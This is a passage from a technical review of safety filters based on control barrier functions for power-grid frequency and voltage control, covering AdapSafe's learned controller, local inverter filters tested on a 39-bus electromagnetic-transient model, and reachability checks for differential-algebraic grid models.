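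Cheng and colleagues also work out what slack does to the safety claim. In discrete time the relaxed condition is

h(xₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − η)h(xₜ) − ε

If ε never exceeds εₘₐₓ, h cannot fall below −εₘₐₓ/η. With η = 0.25 and a largest slack of 0.01 Hz, frequency could go up to 0.04 Hz beyond its limit. This guarantee protects a larger set than the operator asked for. It also requires the bound on ε to hold throughout that larger set, which an inverter with no headroom may not be able to ensure.

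In AdapSafe, the barrier condition can conflict with the RoCoF limit even when there is ample headroom. Once frequency has settled after an outage, the lower frequency limit tightens from 0.8 to 0.5 Hz below nominal, and RoCoF must stay within 0.01 Hz per second. Suppose frequency has settled at 0.6 Hz below nominal. It is then outside the new safe set, so forward invariance does not apply. With α = 1, the barrier condition requires frequency to rise by at least 0.1 Hz per second, ten times the RoCoF limit. Both constraints can hold only if α is at most 0.1.

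### Estimating the model's error

The filter calculates dω/dt from nominal values of inertia, damping and the other parameters. To correct for errors in these values, Wan and colleagues use a statistical method called a Gaussian process to estimate the difference between the state the model predicts and the one that follows. The method bases each estimate on measurements made in similar situations and also calculates how uncertain the estimate is.

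The simplest case has a single past measurement y. Let k be the similarity between that situation and the present one, from 0 to 1, and σ² the variance of the measurement noise. The prediction is then

μ = ky/(1 + σ²), with variance 1 − k²/(1 + σ²)

With σ² = 0.1, the predicted error in an identical situation is 91% of the measured error, and the variance is 0.09. At a similarity of 0.5, the prediction falls to 45% and the variance rises to 0.77. In a completely unfamiliar situation, the predicted error is zero, with the full variance of 1.

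Fitting a separate Gaussian process for every grid condition would take too much computation, so Wan and colleagues fit one and include the current, imprecise model parameters among its inputs. They keep only the data from the most recent episode, because a Gaussian process's computation time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. However, that episode may have involved a different inertia and a different outage from the current ones.

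Cheng and colleagues subtract a multiple of the prediction's standard deviation from the prediction, so their filter acts more cautiously where data are scarce. The constraint printed for AdapSafe has no such margin. If the estimation errors are symmetric, frequency falls faster than predicted about half the time.

Changing inertia also violates an assumption in the theory of Cheng and colleagues, that the model error depends on the state but not on the action. Inertia divides every term of the swing equation, including the control power. If M is 3 instead of the assumed 4, one gigawatt of control power changes RoCoF by 0.33 instead of 0.25 Hz per second, so the error grows with the action. Cheng and colleagues' pendulum test used a model with 40% errors in mass and length, which also change the effect of the control, and the pendulum never left its safe range. The method can evidently tolerate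 some error of this kind, although their proof does not cover it.

### A barrier parameter that depends on risk

A small α leads to large and expensive corrections, while a large α leaves less time to react. AdapSafe therefore varies α with the size of the deviation. With the published settings and |ω| for the size of the deviation in hertz, the rule is

α = exp(−tan(2(|ω| − 0.8)))

The table compares it with a fixed α of 1.

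| Deviation below nominal (Hz) | α | Fastest permitted fall (Hz/s) | With α = 1 (Hz/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13.1 | 7.9 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Losing 2.7 GW when M is 3 makes frequency fall at 0.9 Hz per second at first. A filter with α = 1 permits 0.8 Hz per second at nominal frequency, so it would intervene immediately. The adaptive filter does not intervene until the deviation reaches at least 0.43 Hz. Wan and colleagues compared the adaptive rule with five fixed values for each type of barrier function. The larger values let frequency cross the limit, and no fixed value suited both the fall and the recovery.

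The tangent in the formula jumps from a very large negative to a very large positive value when the frequency deviates from nominal by about 0.015 Hz. At smaller deviations, α is practically zero, and the filter would require the inverters to replace the entire loss immediately. Wan and colleagues limit the range of the tangent's argument, but they do so before doubling it, which is too early to prevent the jump. The jump is easy to remove in software, and the published code may well differ from the formula.

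### Why the replay buffer stores the uncorrected action

The learning algorithm is TD3, a refinement of DDPG that trains two critics and uses the lower of their value estimates. It learns from a replay buffer, which stores the state, action, reward and next state for each past step. Because the filter can change the network's output before the inverters act on it, the stored action could be either the one the network proposed or the one the inverters carried out.

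Wan and colleagues store the proposed action u′ in the buffer instead of the executed action. If the buffer held executed actions, every experience in it would be safe and well rewarded. They argue that the network would then depend on the filter and be slow to learn to act safely on its own. But the reward still comes from the corrected action, so a bad proposal would be stored with a reward it didn't earn. They therefore subtract a penalty of 5|c| from the reward.

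In the earlier example, the filter raised a proposal of 0.1 GW to 0.3 GW. The reward function subtracts 50 points per gigawatt in each step, so it subtracts 15 points for the executed action whether the network proposed 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 GW. This is the action aliasing that Markgraf and colleagues describe. With the penalty, the total deduction is 16 points for a proposal of 0.1 GW, 15.5 for 0.2 GW and 15 for 0.3 GW, so the network can learn in which direction to move its proposal.

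Cheng and colleagues address a similar concern with a different design. They want learning to start from the behaviour the system displayed, so they train another neural network to imitate all the earlier corrections and add its output to the proposal. The filter then has less to correct as learning proceeds. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats what to store as an open design question and benchmarks four options: the proposal, the proposal with a penalty, the safe action, or both the penalised proposal and the safe action.

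### Learning across grid conditions

A network trained on a single grid may do badly when inertia changes, and one trained on a mixture of grids may learn a compromise policy. Wan and colleagues use Meta-Q-Learning (MQL), which has two stages. Meta-training searches for the network weights θ with the best average result over all training tasks, where each task is a grid with its own inertia, droop and outage. A recurrent neural network also gives the policy a summary of the last 30 steps, from which it can infer what sort of grid it is controlling.

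In the adaptation stage, the algorithm collects an episode from the new grid and searches its stored experience for steps that resemble it. It then maximizes

E[β ℓ(θ)] − λ‖θ − θₜᵣₐᵢₙ‖²

where ℓ measures performance, β gives more weight to stored steps that resemble the new grid, and λ keeps the weights near those from meta-training. This makes one episode go a long way, since most of the data come from other grids. The filter stays active throughout, so exploration during adaptation is no less protected than normal operation.

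On a real grid, that one episode might be hard to get. Inertia changes within hours, but outages of 1.8 GW or more are rare, and no operator would cause one to collect data. Adaptation would have to rely on ordinary fluctuations, which may reveal little about behaviour near the limit, or on a simulator with up-to-date parameters. Training also took ten million steps. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* argues for copying an optimizer's solutions instead, partly because reinforcement learning may need a large number of samples.

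### Tests on the British model

Wan and colleagues vary three parameters between 100-second episodes and hold them constant within each episode. Generation loss ranges from 1.8 to 2.7 and is above 2.2 in two thirds of the tasks. H, which is half of M, ranges from 1.5 to 2.5 and is below 2.0 in two thirds of the tasks. The droop coefficient R ranges from 0.2 to 0.3. If the units are those assumed above, this is a demanding test by British standards, because the smallest loss equals the 1.8 GW in NESO's inertia calculation and more than half of the tasks have less inertia than the new minimum of 102 GVA·s.

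In training, both controllers with the barrier filter kept the frequency above the nadir limit in every episode. Unsafe states occurred in about 96.5% of the episodes with plain TD3 and roughly a third of those with MQL alone. The test phase used 50 new tasks and added a conventional controller, the adaptive virtual synchronous machine, which makes an inverter imitate a spinning generator and adjusts its own settings.

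| Controller | Unsafe states | Worst nadir (Hz) | Average control power | Average reward | Settled states above −0.5 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual synchronous machine | 54 | −0.947 | 0.71 | – | 98% |
| TD3 | 57 | −0.833 | 0.05 | −7,738 | 28% |
| MQL | 22 | −0.844 | 0.03 | −6,302 | 42% |
| TD3 with filter | 12 | −0.825 | 0.63 | −8,584 | 99.8% |
| AdapSafe | 0 | −0.797 | 0.27 | −3,345 | 99.97% |

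AdapSafe was the only controller without an unsafe state. It used 62% less control power than the virtual synchronous machine and 57% less than TD3 with the filter, but five to nine times as much as the two unfiltered networks, which saved power by allowing unsafe states. Those networks lose 100 points for an unsafe state, the same as for using one gigawatt for two steps, so a heavier penalty might have made them considerably safer.

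The low control power of TD3 and MQL also explains their poor recovery. After a loss of 2.7 GW with R = 0.3 and an assumed damping of 0.5 GW per hertz, governors alone leave frequency 0.70 Hz below nominal. To bring it back within 0.5 Hz of nominal, the renewable plants must supply about 0.8 GW until secondary control replaces them. After a loss of 1.8 GW with R = 0.2, frequency settles 0.33 Hz below nominal without help from the renewable plants.

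The comparison between TD3 with the filter and AdapSafe does not isolate the effect of meta-learning, because the two were trained with different exploration noise. Wan and colleagues trained AdapSafe without noise because noise delayed when frequency counted as settled. They trained the other networks with a noise level of 0.3, which is more than AdapSafe's average control power. The count of unsafe states is also hard to interpret, since a dozen could come from one long excursion or a dozen short ones.

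### How far the word "guaranteed" holds

AdapSafe had a perfect safety record in training and testing, but this does not establish the "guaranteed safety" that Wan and colleagues claim in their abstract. The strongest evidence against the claim is in the same table, where TD3 with the filter also had a perfect record in training but produced 12 unsafe states and a nadir of −0.825 Hz in testing. With Tabas and Zhang's gauge map, an untrained network is as safe as a trained one. If the barrier filter enforced safety in the same way, safety would not depend on which network proposed the actions. AdapSafe's perfect record must therefore depend partly on its network, whose contribution to safety has been tested but not proved.

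In the underlying theorem, Cheng and colleagues prove that the safe set is forward invariant with probability 1 − δ, provided that the program never needs slack. This probability comes from the confidence interval of the Gaussian process, which they describe for one state at a time, so it is not the probability that a whole episode is safe. If the interval held with 95% probability at each of 100 steps, and independently, it would hold at all of them with a probability of only 0.6%. The real probability of a safe episode is likely to be much higher, because a missed interval need not mean a violation and errors at neighbouring states are usually correlated. AdapSafe has no confidence margin in its constraint, so even the per-step probability does not apply to it.

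If the filter overestimates inertia, frequency falls faster than α allows, but the permitted rate of fall is still zero at the frequency limit. A filter that acts continuously and has an accurate value for the power imbalance would therefore stop the fall in time. In practice, the controller acts in steps, and lower inertia lets frequency fall further between steps.

An error in the size of the outage does more harm. Suppose the filter assumes a loss of 2.2 GW when 2.7 GW is missing, and the Gaussian process has not yet detected the difference. At the frequency limit, the filter requires only enough power to balance a 2.2 GW loss, so frequency keeps falling. With M = 4 and α fixed at 1, frequency could fall 0.125 Hz past the limit before the filter's growing response makes up for the missing 0.5 GW. With the adaptive rule, it could fall about 0.18 Hz past, because α continues to shrink beyond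 the limit. A small α makes the filter cautious inside the safe set but weakens its correction outside it. If the error exceeds about 0.6 GW, the adaptive rule never requires enough extra power to stop the fall. A rule that raised α again outside the safe set would avoid this.

The worst nadir, −0.797 Hz, is 0.003 Hz inside the limit. The margin is small partly by design, since a filter that makes the smallest possible correction lets frequency come close to the limit. But it leaves almost no room for measurement errors. Yuan and colleagues' noise test used errors of up to 0.05 Hz, about 17 times the margin. An operator could set the filter's limit to 0.75 Hz, which would use more control power.

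Finally, the 50 test tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. Zero failures in 50 independent tasks gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 6% of such tasks would fail. This is weak evidence for a limit that protects customers from disconnection, and random sampling seldom finds the worst cases. The chance that a task combines a loss in the top tenth of its range, inertia in the bottom tenth and governors in the weakest tenth is about 0.16%, so 50 tasks would most likely include no such case. Simulating the extreme combinations directly would take only a few runs. The tests also do not vary the power limits of the renewable plants, although a shortage of headroom is the most obvious reason for slack.

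### Several areas and unknown parameters

A follow-up, AdapSafe2 (2024), extends the approach to grids with several areas and unknown parameters. Both extensions address gaps in the original, which models all of Britain with a single frequency and starts from nominal parameters. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, place AdapSafe2 among the methods that build barrier corrections into reinforcement learning to deal with changing conditions and model uncertainty.

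With several areas, each one has its own frequency and barrier condition. If Tᵢ is the power that area i exports to its neighbours, its inverters and plants must deliver at least

Lᵢ + Tᵢ − Pᵢ + Dᵢωᵢ − Mᵢαhᵢ

Power exchange between areas couples their filters. When one area loses a power station, its frequency falls and it draws power from its neighbours. A neighbour that exports 0.5 GW has 0.5 GW less for itself, so its filter may have to act even though nothing has failed there. If a filter cannot measure the exports, it has to treat them as model error, which changes whenever a neighbouring controller updates its policy. The areas' power limits also interact, because a shortage in one area disturbs its neighbours.

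Unknown parameters make it harder to certify the first actions. AdapSafe corrects a nominal model, whereas a controller without one must learn from data how strongly its own power affects frequency, which is 1/M in the swing equation. This is difficult in quiet operation because, with M = 4, an adjustment of 0.1 GW changes RoCoF by only 0.025 Hz per second, which random load changes can easily hide. Until the controller has enough data, any safety claim must rest on prior assumptions, such as a minimum inertia and a maximum outage size.

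A central controller can coordinate the areas instead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning-based Automatic Generation Control* (2025) uses one learning agent with barrier functions for secondary control. In tests on a linear two-area model, the barrier filter prevented failures during learning. Secondary control is slow enough for measurements from all areas to arrive in time. There is much less time to communicate while frequency falls to its nadir, so distributed controllers such as Mo and Liu's are better suited to that phase.

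## A local inverter filter tested on a detailed electrical model

AdapSafe's tests don't show how much of its safety comes from the barrier filter and how much from the neural network that proposes the actions. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese designed a filter that corrects ordinary droop control without any learning, so any improvement over droop comes from the filter alone. They also tested it on a far more detailed grid model than the one they used to design it.

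The filter is meant for grid-following inverters, which track the voltage wave of the existing grid and inject power in step with it. (Grid-forming inverters produce a voltage wave of their own, much as a generator does.) The part that does the tracking, the phase-locked loop or PLL, also measures the local frequency. Inverter i aims to deliver

pᵢ = p̄ᵢ − Dᵢωᵢ + zᵢ

where p̄ᵢ is its scheduled power, −Dᵢωᵢ is its droop response and zᵢ is the filter's correction. The correction is zero unless the frequency at that bus is heading for a limit too quickly.

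### The ideal filter and the information it needs

The barrier condition is the one AdapSafe uses, here applied to both limits:

−a(ωᵢ − ωₘᵢₙ) ≤ dωᵢ/dt ≤ a(ωₘₐₓ − ωᵢ)

The number a has the role of AdapSafe's α. An inverter has no rotor, so in the design model the frequency at its bus is a weighted average of the generators' frequencies, with more weight on generators that are electrically close. If Φ is the matrix of these weights and M the diagonal matrix of the generators' inertias, corrections z change RoCoF at the inverter buses by Γz, with

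Γ = Φ M⁻¹ Φᵀ

The ideal filter is a quadratic program that chooses the z that minimizes ½zᵀΓz while meeting the barrier condition at every inverter bus. The objective measures how strongly the corrections push the generators, with more weight on those with little inertia. It does not include the price of the power or the headroom of each inverter.

With no limits on power, the program always has a solution, and Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese prove that it makes the frequency band forward invariant at the inverter buses. This guarantee does not cover the generators, because an average can stay inside the band while one of the frequencies being averaged does not.

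The inverters can't solve this program separately because power from each one also changes RoCoF at the other's bus. Suppose a system has two generators, each with an inertia of 2 GW per hertz per second, and two inverters. The frequency at each inverter's bus is a weighted average, with 80% of the weight on the nearer generator's frequency and 20% on the other's. One gigawatt from an inverter then changes RoCoF by 0.34 Hz per second at its own bus and by 0.16 Hz per second at the other. If the frequencies at both buses are falling 0.1 Hz per second too fast, 0.2 GW from each inverter is enough, but an inverter that didn't account for the other's contribution would add 0.29 GW.

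The program also has to predict what RoCoF would be without the corrections, which requires the angle, frequency and mechanical power of every generator, as well as every load and scheduled power. Collecting this data and returning an answer while frequency is still falling is impractical on a large grid, so the ideal filter serves only as a benchmark.

### One number at each inverter

The program needs the state of the whole grid only to work out RoCoF, which each inverter can estimate from its own frequency measurement. Let rᵢ be the amount by which frequency is falling too fast:

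rᵢ = −a(ωᵢ − ωₘᵢₙ) − dωᵢ/dt

For low frequency, each inverter then updates a single number:

ε dzᵢ/dt = −zᵢ + max(0, zᵢ + k rᵢ)

Here ε is the filter's time constant and k is a gain. A mirrored term handles high frequency. While the correction is active, the equation reduces to dzᵢ/dt = k rᵢ/ε. The inverter adds power while frequency falls faster than the condition permits, and withdraws the extra power once the fall is slower than that limit.

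In the example, suppose the lower limit is 0.07 Hz below nominal and a = 1. Both buses are 0.05 Hz below nominal, where the condition permits frequency to fall by at most 0.02 Hz per second, but frequency at both is falling at 0.12 Hz per second. With k = 2 GW per hertz per second and ε = 10 ms, each inverter starts to add power at a rate of 20 GW per second. This rate declines as the added power improves RoCoF. If nothing else changes, each inverter delivers about 0.19 GW after 30 ms, close to the ideal 0.2 GW, without data from the other inverter.

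Unlike the controller of Yuan and colleagues, the local filter does not require a value for the uncontrolled power at its bus, because it never calculates how much power is needed. It keeps adjusting until the measured RoCoF is acceptable, which causes a short lag.

If the state of the grid is held fixed, any point where the local updates stop changing solves the ideal program. If all inverters use the same gain k, the proof that the updates stay near that solution requires k times the largest eigenvalue of Γ to be less than 2. In the example the eigenvalue is 0.5, so k must be below 4. Halving the inertia halves this limit, and adding inverters also lowers it. The inverters exchange no data in operation, but an engineer needs a grid model and a minimum inertia to choose the gains.

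Earlier barrier designs for grids were less local or covered different limits. The controller of Zhang and Cortés uses data from neighbouring buses and lines. *Distributed Barrier Certificates for Safe Operation of Inverter-Based Microgrids* (Kundu, Geng and colleagues, 2019) covers voltage limits and leaves frequency to later work. The direct forerunner is *Local Safety Filters for Networked Systems via Two-Time-Scale Design* (Dall'Anese, 2026), in which every inverter imitates a rotor with its own inertia, so the program splits into one formula per bus. A simulation of a 14-bus grid with ten inverter buses showed no violations of the 59.5 Hz limit when ε was small enough. The newer filter drops the imitated rotor, so its inverters are coupled through Γ.

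### What the error bound says

The local filter lags behind the ideal one and therefore loses the proof of invariance. Dall'Anese states outright that the earlier version does not, in general, guarantee safety. In its place, Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese prove a bound on how far the two filters can drive the grid apart. If both start from the same state inside the band, frequency at an inverter bus can pass its limit by at most about

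C · [ε(e₀ + v) + m + s]

with the constants on the individual terms left out.

- e₀ is the filter's error at the start.
- v reflects how fast the grid's state and its loads change.
- m is the error in the measured frequency and RoCoF.
- s is the largest gap between the power the filter requests and the power the inverter delivers.

A faster filter shrinks only the first term. Measurement error and missing power remain however small ε is.

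The bound assumes that loads change without jumps. After a sudden step, one can apply the bound again starting from that moment, but e₀ then includes the whole correction needed for the step. The factor C grows exponentially with the total time the filters are active, so the bound is most useful for short interventions. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese do not calculate the bound for their test grid, where this growth would probably make it much larger than the violations that occur. If an engineer could obtain a usable value, they could tighten the filter's limits by that amount, as Dall'Anese suggests.

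Measurement error matters because the filter relies on RoCoF. The estimator takes the difference between the current frequency and a smoothed copy of the frequency signal, then divides it by the smoothing time. With a smoothing time of 10 ms, the value in the 14-bus test, a sudden error of 0.001 Hz in the frequency reading becomes a RoCoF error of 0.1 Hz per second. That equals the entire excess the filter had to correct in the example above. The filter's own lag averages out some of the rapid noise, but a longer lag also lets frequency fall further. Where there are more inverters than generators, the proof also limits the combined error, which must stay below 0.07 Hz per second for a band of ±0.07 Hz and a = 1.

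Missing power is the other term that speed can't remove. Each inverter cuts its correction off at its own power limit, which in general is not the best response for the grid as a whole. The limit can also cause windup. While an inverter is at its limit and frequency still falls too fast, zᵢ keeps rising even though the delivered power cannot. The inverter may then stay at full power after the need has passed, until zᵢ comes down. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese acknowledge that their result does not exclude windup, but they don't expect it to persist where droop brings frequency back inside the band. A common remedy is to freeze zᵢ while the inverter is at its limit.

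### Three tests on the 39-bus system

The design model represents each generator by its angle, frequency and mechanical power, and assumes that inverters deliver the requested power instantly. The test model is an electromagnetic-transient (EMT) model, which also calculates fast changes in currents and voltages inside generators, lines and inverters. It includes the PLL, the inverter's power and current controls, and the generators' voltage regulators and stabilizers.

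Every test applies the same disturbance to a modified 60 Hz, 39-bus system. After a quarter of a second, load jumps by 300 MW at bus 35, 150 MW at bus 2 and 75 MW at bus 29. The filters have to keep the frequency at the inverter buses within 0.07 Hz of nominal.

| Inverters | Generators | Power available to the filters | Inverter frequencies with filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Sufficient | All within the band |
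| 7 | 3 | Sufficient | All within the band |
| 5 | 5 | Limited; buses 34 and 36 saturate | Bus 36 falls below the limit |

With droop alone, inverter frequencies fell below the limit in both grid configurations. The filters prevented this, and their action faded as droop took over. They also reduced the frequency dips at the generators, although no filter acts there. In the configuration with seven inverters and three generators, Γ is singular, so different ways of dividing the control effort among the inverters have the same effect on the grid. The local updates still settled on an adequate division.

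The third test is the most useful for an operator because it changes only the available power, and the filter then fails to keep frequency within its limit. A central controller could have drawn more power from the three of five inverters that did not saturate, but a local filter responds only to the frequency at its own bus and receives no signal that another inverter has saturated. Droop control would not fix this. The grid needs enough reserve in the right places, which is harder to arrange when headroom varies with the weather.

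The ±0.07 Hz band is narrow, about a third of Britain's normal operating range on either side of nominal. The filters therefore act after a moderate disturbance, and the tests don't reproduce an emergency in which frequency nears the level at which customers are disconnected. A larger disturbance could push inverters to their current limits and make it harder for the PLL to track the grid voltage.

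A larger lasting imbalance would also change the filters' task. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (Dall'Anese, Simpson-Porco and colleagues, 2026) gives a total primary response of about 17 GW per hertz for a similar 39-bus grid. With that response, frequency would settle about 0.03 Hz below nominal after the 525 MW load increase, well inside the band, and the filters could switch off. With an imbalance above 1.2 GW, frequency would settle outside the band, and the filters would have to keep supplying power until secondary control took over. The error bound would keep growing during that time.

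### Where the two models part

Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese also varied the time constant ε in both the reduced model and the EMT model. Neither model showed a violation at the tested values up to about 0.012 seconds. At larger values, violations appeared and grew. In the EMT model, they started at a smaller ε and were more sensitive to ε.

The filter's time constant had to be shorter than one cycle of a 60 Hz grid, which lasts 16.7 ms, and the RoCoF estimator had to be faster still. The 12 ms figure is specific to this grid, disturbance and tuning. While a correction is active, only the ratio k/ε matters, so doubling the gain has the same effect as halving the time constant.

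The earlier onset plausibly comes from delays that the reduced model leaves out. In the EMT model, the PLL takes time to register a change in frequency, and the inverter's controls take time to deliver the requested power. These delays add to the filter's own, so the filter acts more slowly than in the reduced model.

This matters for every guarantee that researchers prove on a reduced model, because for some values of ε the reduced grid stays inside the band and the more realistic one doesn't. At those values, a proof for the reduced model could be correct and frequency would still cross the limit in the more realistic one. Enlarging the disturbance set, as Tabas and Zhang suggest for model errors, might cover the difference, but the set would have to allow for the fact that an error caused by lag depends on what the controller does, and a more aggressive controller can make it larger.

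A comparison without barrier filters indicates how much a reduced model and an EMT model can differ. Dall'Anese and colleagues applied a 250 MW load step to a 39-bus system and compared the frequencies in the two models. The root-mean-square error was between 1.8% and 8.0% of the peak deviation over the whole response, but only 0.5% to 2.4% from two seconds onwards. The models therefore differ most just after a disturbance, when these filters act.

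Errors of a few per cent, though small for most engineering purposes, matter for a filter that makes the smallest correction it can. At AdapSafe's worst nadir, an error of 1% would be 0.008 Hz, more than twice the remaining margin.

The EMT model is itself a simplification. Dall'Anese and colleagues, who used the same software for their comparison, modelled the average behaviour of inverters and left out the switching of individual transistors. They consider switching too fast to matter for frequency control, which seems reasonable. The lags between an inverter and the rest of its plant are a bigger omission.

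### Sampling, delays and other untested conditions

The filter equation runs continuously, whereas a real controller reads its measurements at intervals and sends commands that take time to arrive. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese leave sampled data and delays to future work. Data from five plants on the French transmission grid suggest that this will be the hardest step. Ghimire, Venkatasubramanian and Torresan (2025), in *Impact of Communication Delay and Sampling on Small-Signal Stability*, list how often each plant's central controller updates its commands and how long these take to reach the inverters:

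| Plant | Time between commands (ms) | Communication delay (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 500 | 100 |
| Solar | 1,000 | 750 |
| Solar | 60 | 118 |
| Wind | 300 | 50 |
| Wind | 150 | 9 |

Even the shortest interval is five times the 12 ms at which the simulated filter still worked. Delays can also destabilize a plant that has no barrier filter. In a simulation by Ghimire and colleagues, a 900 MVA plant was stable but poorly damped with a delay of 20 ms and unstable with 40 ms. They also found systems that become unstable as the delay grows and stable again when it grows further, so reducing the delay does not always improve stability.

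With the equipment in the table, at least, this filter therefore cannot run in a plant's central controller and would have to run inside each inverter, as its designers intend. But each inverter in the 39-bus test represents all the inverter capacity at its bus, which in practice may be a plant with many units. If 100 equal inverters share a bus, the condition on the gains applies to their total, so each may use only a hundredth of the gain allowed for a single large one. The tests do not cover how these filters would interact with one another or with the plant controller, which may be regulating the plant's total output at the same time.

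Dall'Anese and colleagues also ask whether such filters can work in grid-forming inverters and flexible loads, how to keep the local conditions feasible when batteries have limited energy as well as limited power, and whether the grid stays stable when filters act on different kinds of equipment. They argue that engineers must design the PLL, the RoCoF estimator and the filter together. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese report no test with random measurement noise, which would expose a poor match between the three.

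The filter is also untested with a learned policy beneath it, and Dall'Anese used droop in the simulation. The newer proofs assume a linear droop response. The proofs for the 14-bus version allow any sufficiently smooth local controller that makes the effects of different starting states on the unfiltered grid fade at a steady exponential rate. A neural network could meet these conditions, but someone would have to prove that it does.

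Finally, all three tests used the same load increases, so none of them tested the upper frequency limit. More simulations would help, but they can't cover every disturbance. *Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) combines a barrier filter with formal verification, which covers a range of disturbances at once.

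## Checking a filtered grid against every assumed disturbance

The method in *Power System CBFs* uses a barrier filter to correct unsafe commands during operation. Before operation, an offline calculation encloses every state the grid could reach under a range of disturbances and checks whether any of those states breaks a limit. The method also covers voltage, which most barrier filters for grids leave out.

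### Why most models leave out bus voltages

Rotor speeds and valve positions change gradually, and differential equations describe how fast. The power flowing into each bus, however, has to equal the power flowing out at every instant, which is an algebraic equation with no time derivative. A differential-algebraic model keeps both kinds:

dx/dt = f(x, v, u, w)

0 = g(x, v, u, w)

Here x contains the states of the generators and their controllers, v the voltages and angles at the buses, u the commands, and w the loads and other uncontrolled power.

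Engineers often eliminate v by assuming that every load behaves like a fixed impedance. They can then solve the network equations in advance, which leaves only direct connections between generators. This reduces the model to a set of ordinary differential equations, the form for which most control methods were developed. However, a filter that uses this reduced model can't enforce limits on the eliminated voltages.

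Keeping v takes an extra step because no equation directly gives its rate of change. Suppose the voltage at a bus is v = E − 0.2w, where E is a generator's internal voltage, w is the load, and all quantities are per unit (p.u.), or fractions of a reference value. Differentiating gives dv/dt = dE/dt − 0.2 dw/dt. If the load rises by 0.5 p.u. per second, the voltage falls by 0.1 p.u. per second unless the generator compensates. For a whole network, this step requires inverting a matrix that describes how the balance equations change with v, and the method assumes the inverse exists.

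*Verification and Forward Invariance of Control Barrier Functions for Differential-Algebraic Systems* (Zhang, Kazma and colleagues, 2026) derives barrier conditions that include this indirect motion. *Safe Control of Semi-Explicit Differential-Algebraic Systems* (Kazma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests such a filter on one generator and one load. The filter kept the barrier function above zero, with a minimum of 0.035. With a filter that ignored the algebraic equations, it fell to −0.23 and the peak command was 86 times as large. With droop alone, it fell to −1.22. The filter was meant to protect the load's voltage, but the model holds the load's power and the generator's internal voltage constant, which fixes the load's voltage too. Only the speed and angles, which the barrier function also includes, could leave the safe set. The test therefore shows that the filter needs the correct derivative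 of the barrier function, but it doesn't show that the filter protects voltage.

### Commands that reach frequency indirectly

A barrier condition is useful only if the command appears in it. Consider a generator whose governor takes time to respond:

dω/dt = (P − w)/M

dP/dt = (u − P)/T

P is the extra mechanical power, w is the extra load, u is the governor's command and T is the governor's response time. With a limit 0.5 Hz below nominal, h = ω + 0.5, and the usual condition is dω/dt ≥ −αh. This condition doesn't contain u, so a filter can't enforce it directly by changing the command. The command first appears in the second derivative of frequency, so the relative degree is two.

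A high-order barrier function applies the condition in stages:

ψ₁ = dh/dt + αh

ψ₂ = dψ₁/dt + αψ₁ ≥ 0

If ψ₂ is never negative and ψ₁ starts at or above zero, ψ₁ stays at or above zero. Since ψ₁ ≥ 0 is the usual barrier condition, h also stays non-negative. Suppose α = 1 and frequency is 0.3 Hz below nominal and falling at 0.1 Hz per second. Then h = 0.2, ψ₁ = 0.1, and ψ₂ ≥ 0 means the fall must not speed up. If T is half a second and load is rising by 1 GW per second, the command must exceed the present mechanical power by at least 0.5 GW.

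If frequency were falling at 0.3 Hz per second instead, ψ₁ would be −0.1 and the grid would already be outside the guaranteed set, even though frequency would still be 0.2 Hz from its limit. Any steady state within the limits is a valid starting point, because all derivatives are zero there.

In the simulated controllers, commands also act directly on algebraic equations. If the voltage in the earlier example were v = E − 0.2w + 0.1u, its rate of change would contain du/dt, and the barrier condition would restrict both the command and how fast it changes. Albustami, Taha and Johnson avoid this with a pre-filter:

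τ du/dt = ν − u

The safety filter now chooses ν, and u follows with a short lag. The time constant τ is 0.05 seconds for governors and 0.02 seconds for exciters, the devices that regulate a generator's voltage. The pre-filter raises the relative degree by one, to three for frequency and to four or five for voltage, depending on the exciter. The guarantee applies only to a grid with the pre-filter installed.

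Their frequency barrier covers both limits with one function, h = 0.5² − ω², so the command's effect on the third derivative is proportional to ω and disappears at nominal frequency. The proof requires this effect to be nonzero throughout the region it covers, so it excludes the state in which a grid normally starts. A check of 30 random states found no zero, but a random state would almost never be at exactly nominal frequency. Using a separate function for each limit would be an easy fix.

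### The online filter

The online filter is a quadratic program like AdapSafe's, but with a separate barrier condition and slack variable for each protected frequency or voltage. The proposed command can come from any controller whose output varies continuously with the grid's state, and *Power System CBFs* explicitly includes learned policies. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition, and a recurrent network's memory can be added to the state.

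The filter can also test whether a condition can be met. It evaluates the condition using the most helpful command within the limits and the worst assumed disturbance derivative. If the condition fails, no command within the limits is sufficient, and the shortfall is the smallest slack that makes the problem solvable.

The filter needs much more information than the local inverter filter of Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese, which uses only the frequency at its own bus. It needs the state of every generator and controller, every load, and the loads' derivatives, up to the second for frequency and the fourth for voltage on the 39-bus system. The simulations use exact values for all of these. On a real grid, even slight measurement noise would make a fourth derivative meaningless unless the controller used a forecast or heavy smoothing.

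### Enclosing every trajectory

The offline stage is a reachability analysis. Take the one-frequency grid from the gauge map example, without a controller and with disturbances of up to 0.5 GW in either direction:

x′ = 0.98x + 0.02d

If frequency starts within 0.01 Hz of nominal, it is within 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0198 Hz after one step. Repeating the calculation gives a bound of 0.23 Hz after 30 steps, or 1.5 seconds. These 30 calculations cover every possible disturbance sequence, and there would be about a billion of those even if the disturbance could take only its two extreme values at each step. An operator who simulates selected contingencies checks only those cases.

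With many states, the interval becomes a zonotope, a symmetric shape built by adding line segments in different directions to a centre. A linear step moves the centre and transforms each segment, and a disturbance adds more segments. The grid's equations are nonlinear, so the program linearizes them around the centre at every step and adds a box large enough to contain the error. It also merges segments when there are more than 50 per state. These approximations can only enlarge the set, so if it stays within the limits, every trajectory of the model does too, but if it crosses a limit, the result is inconclusive.

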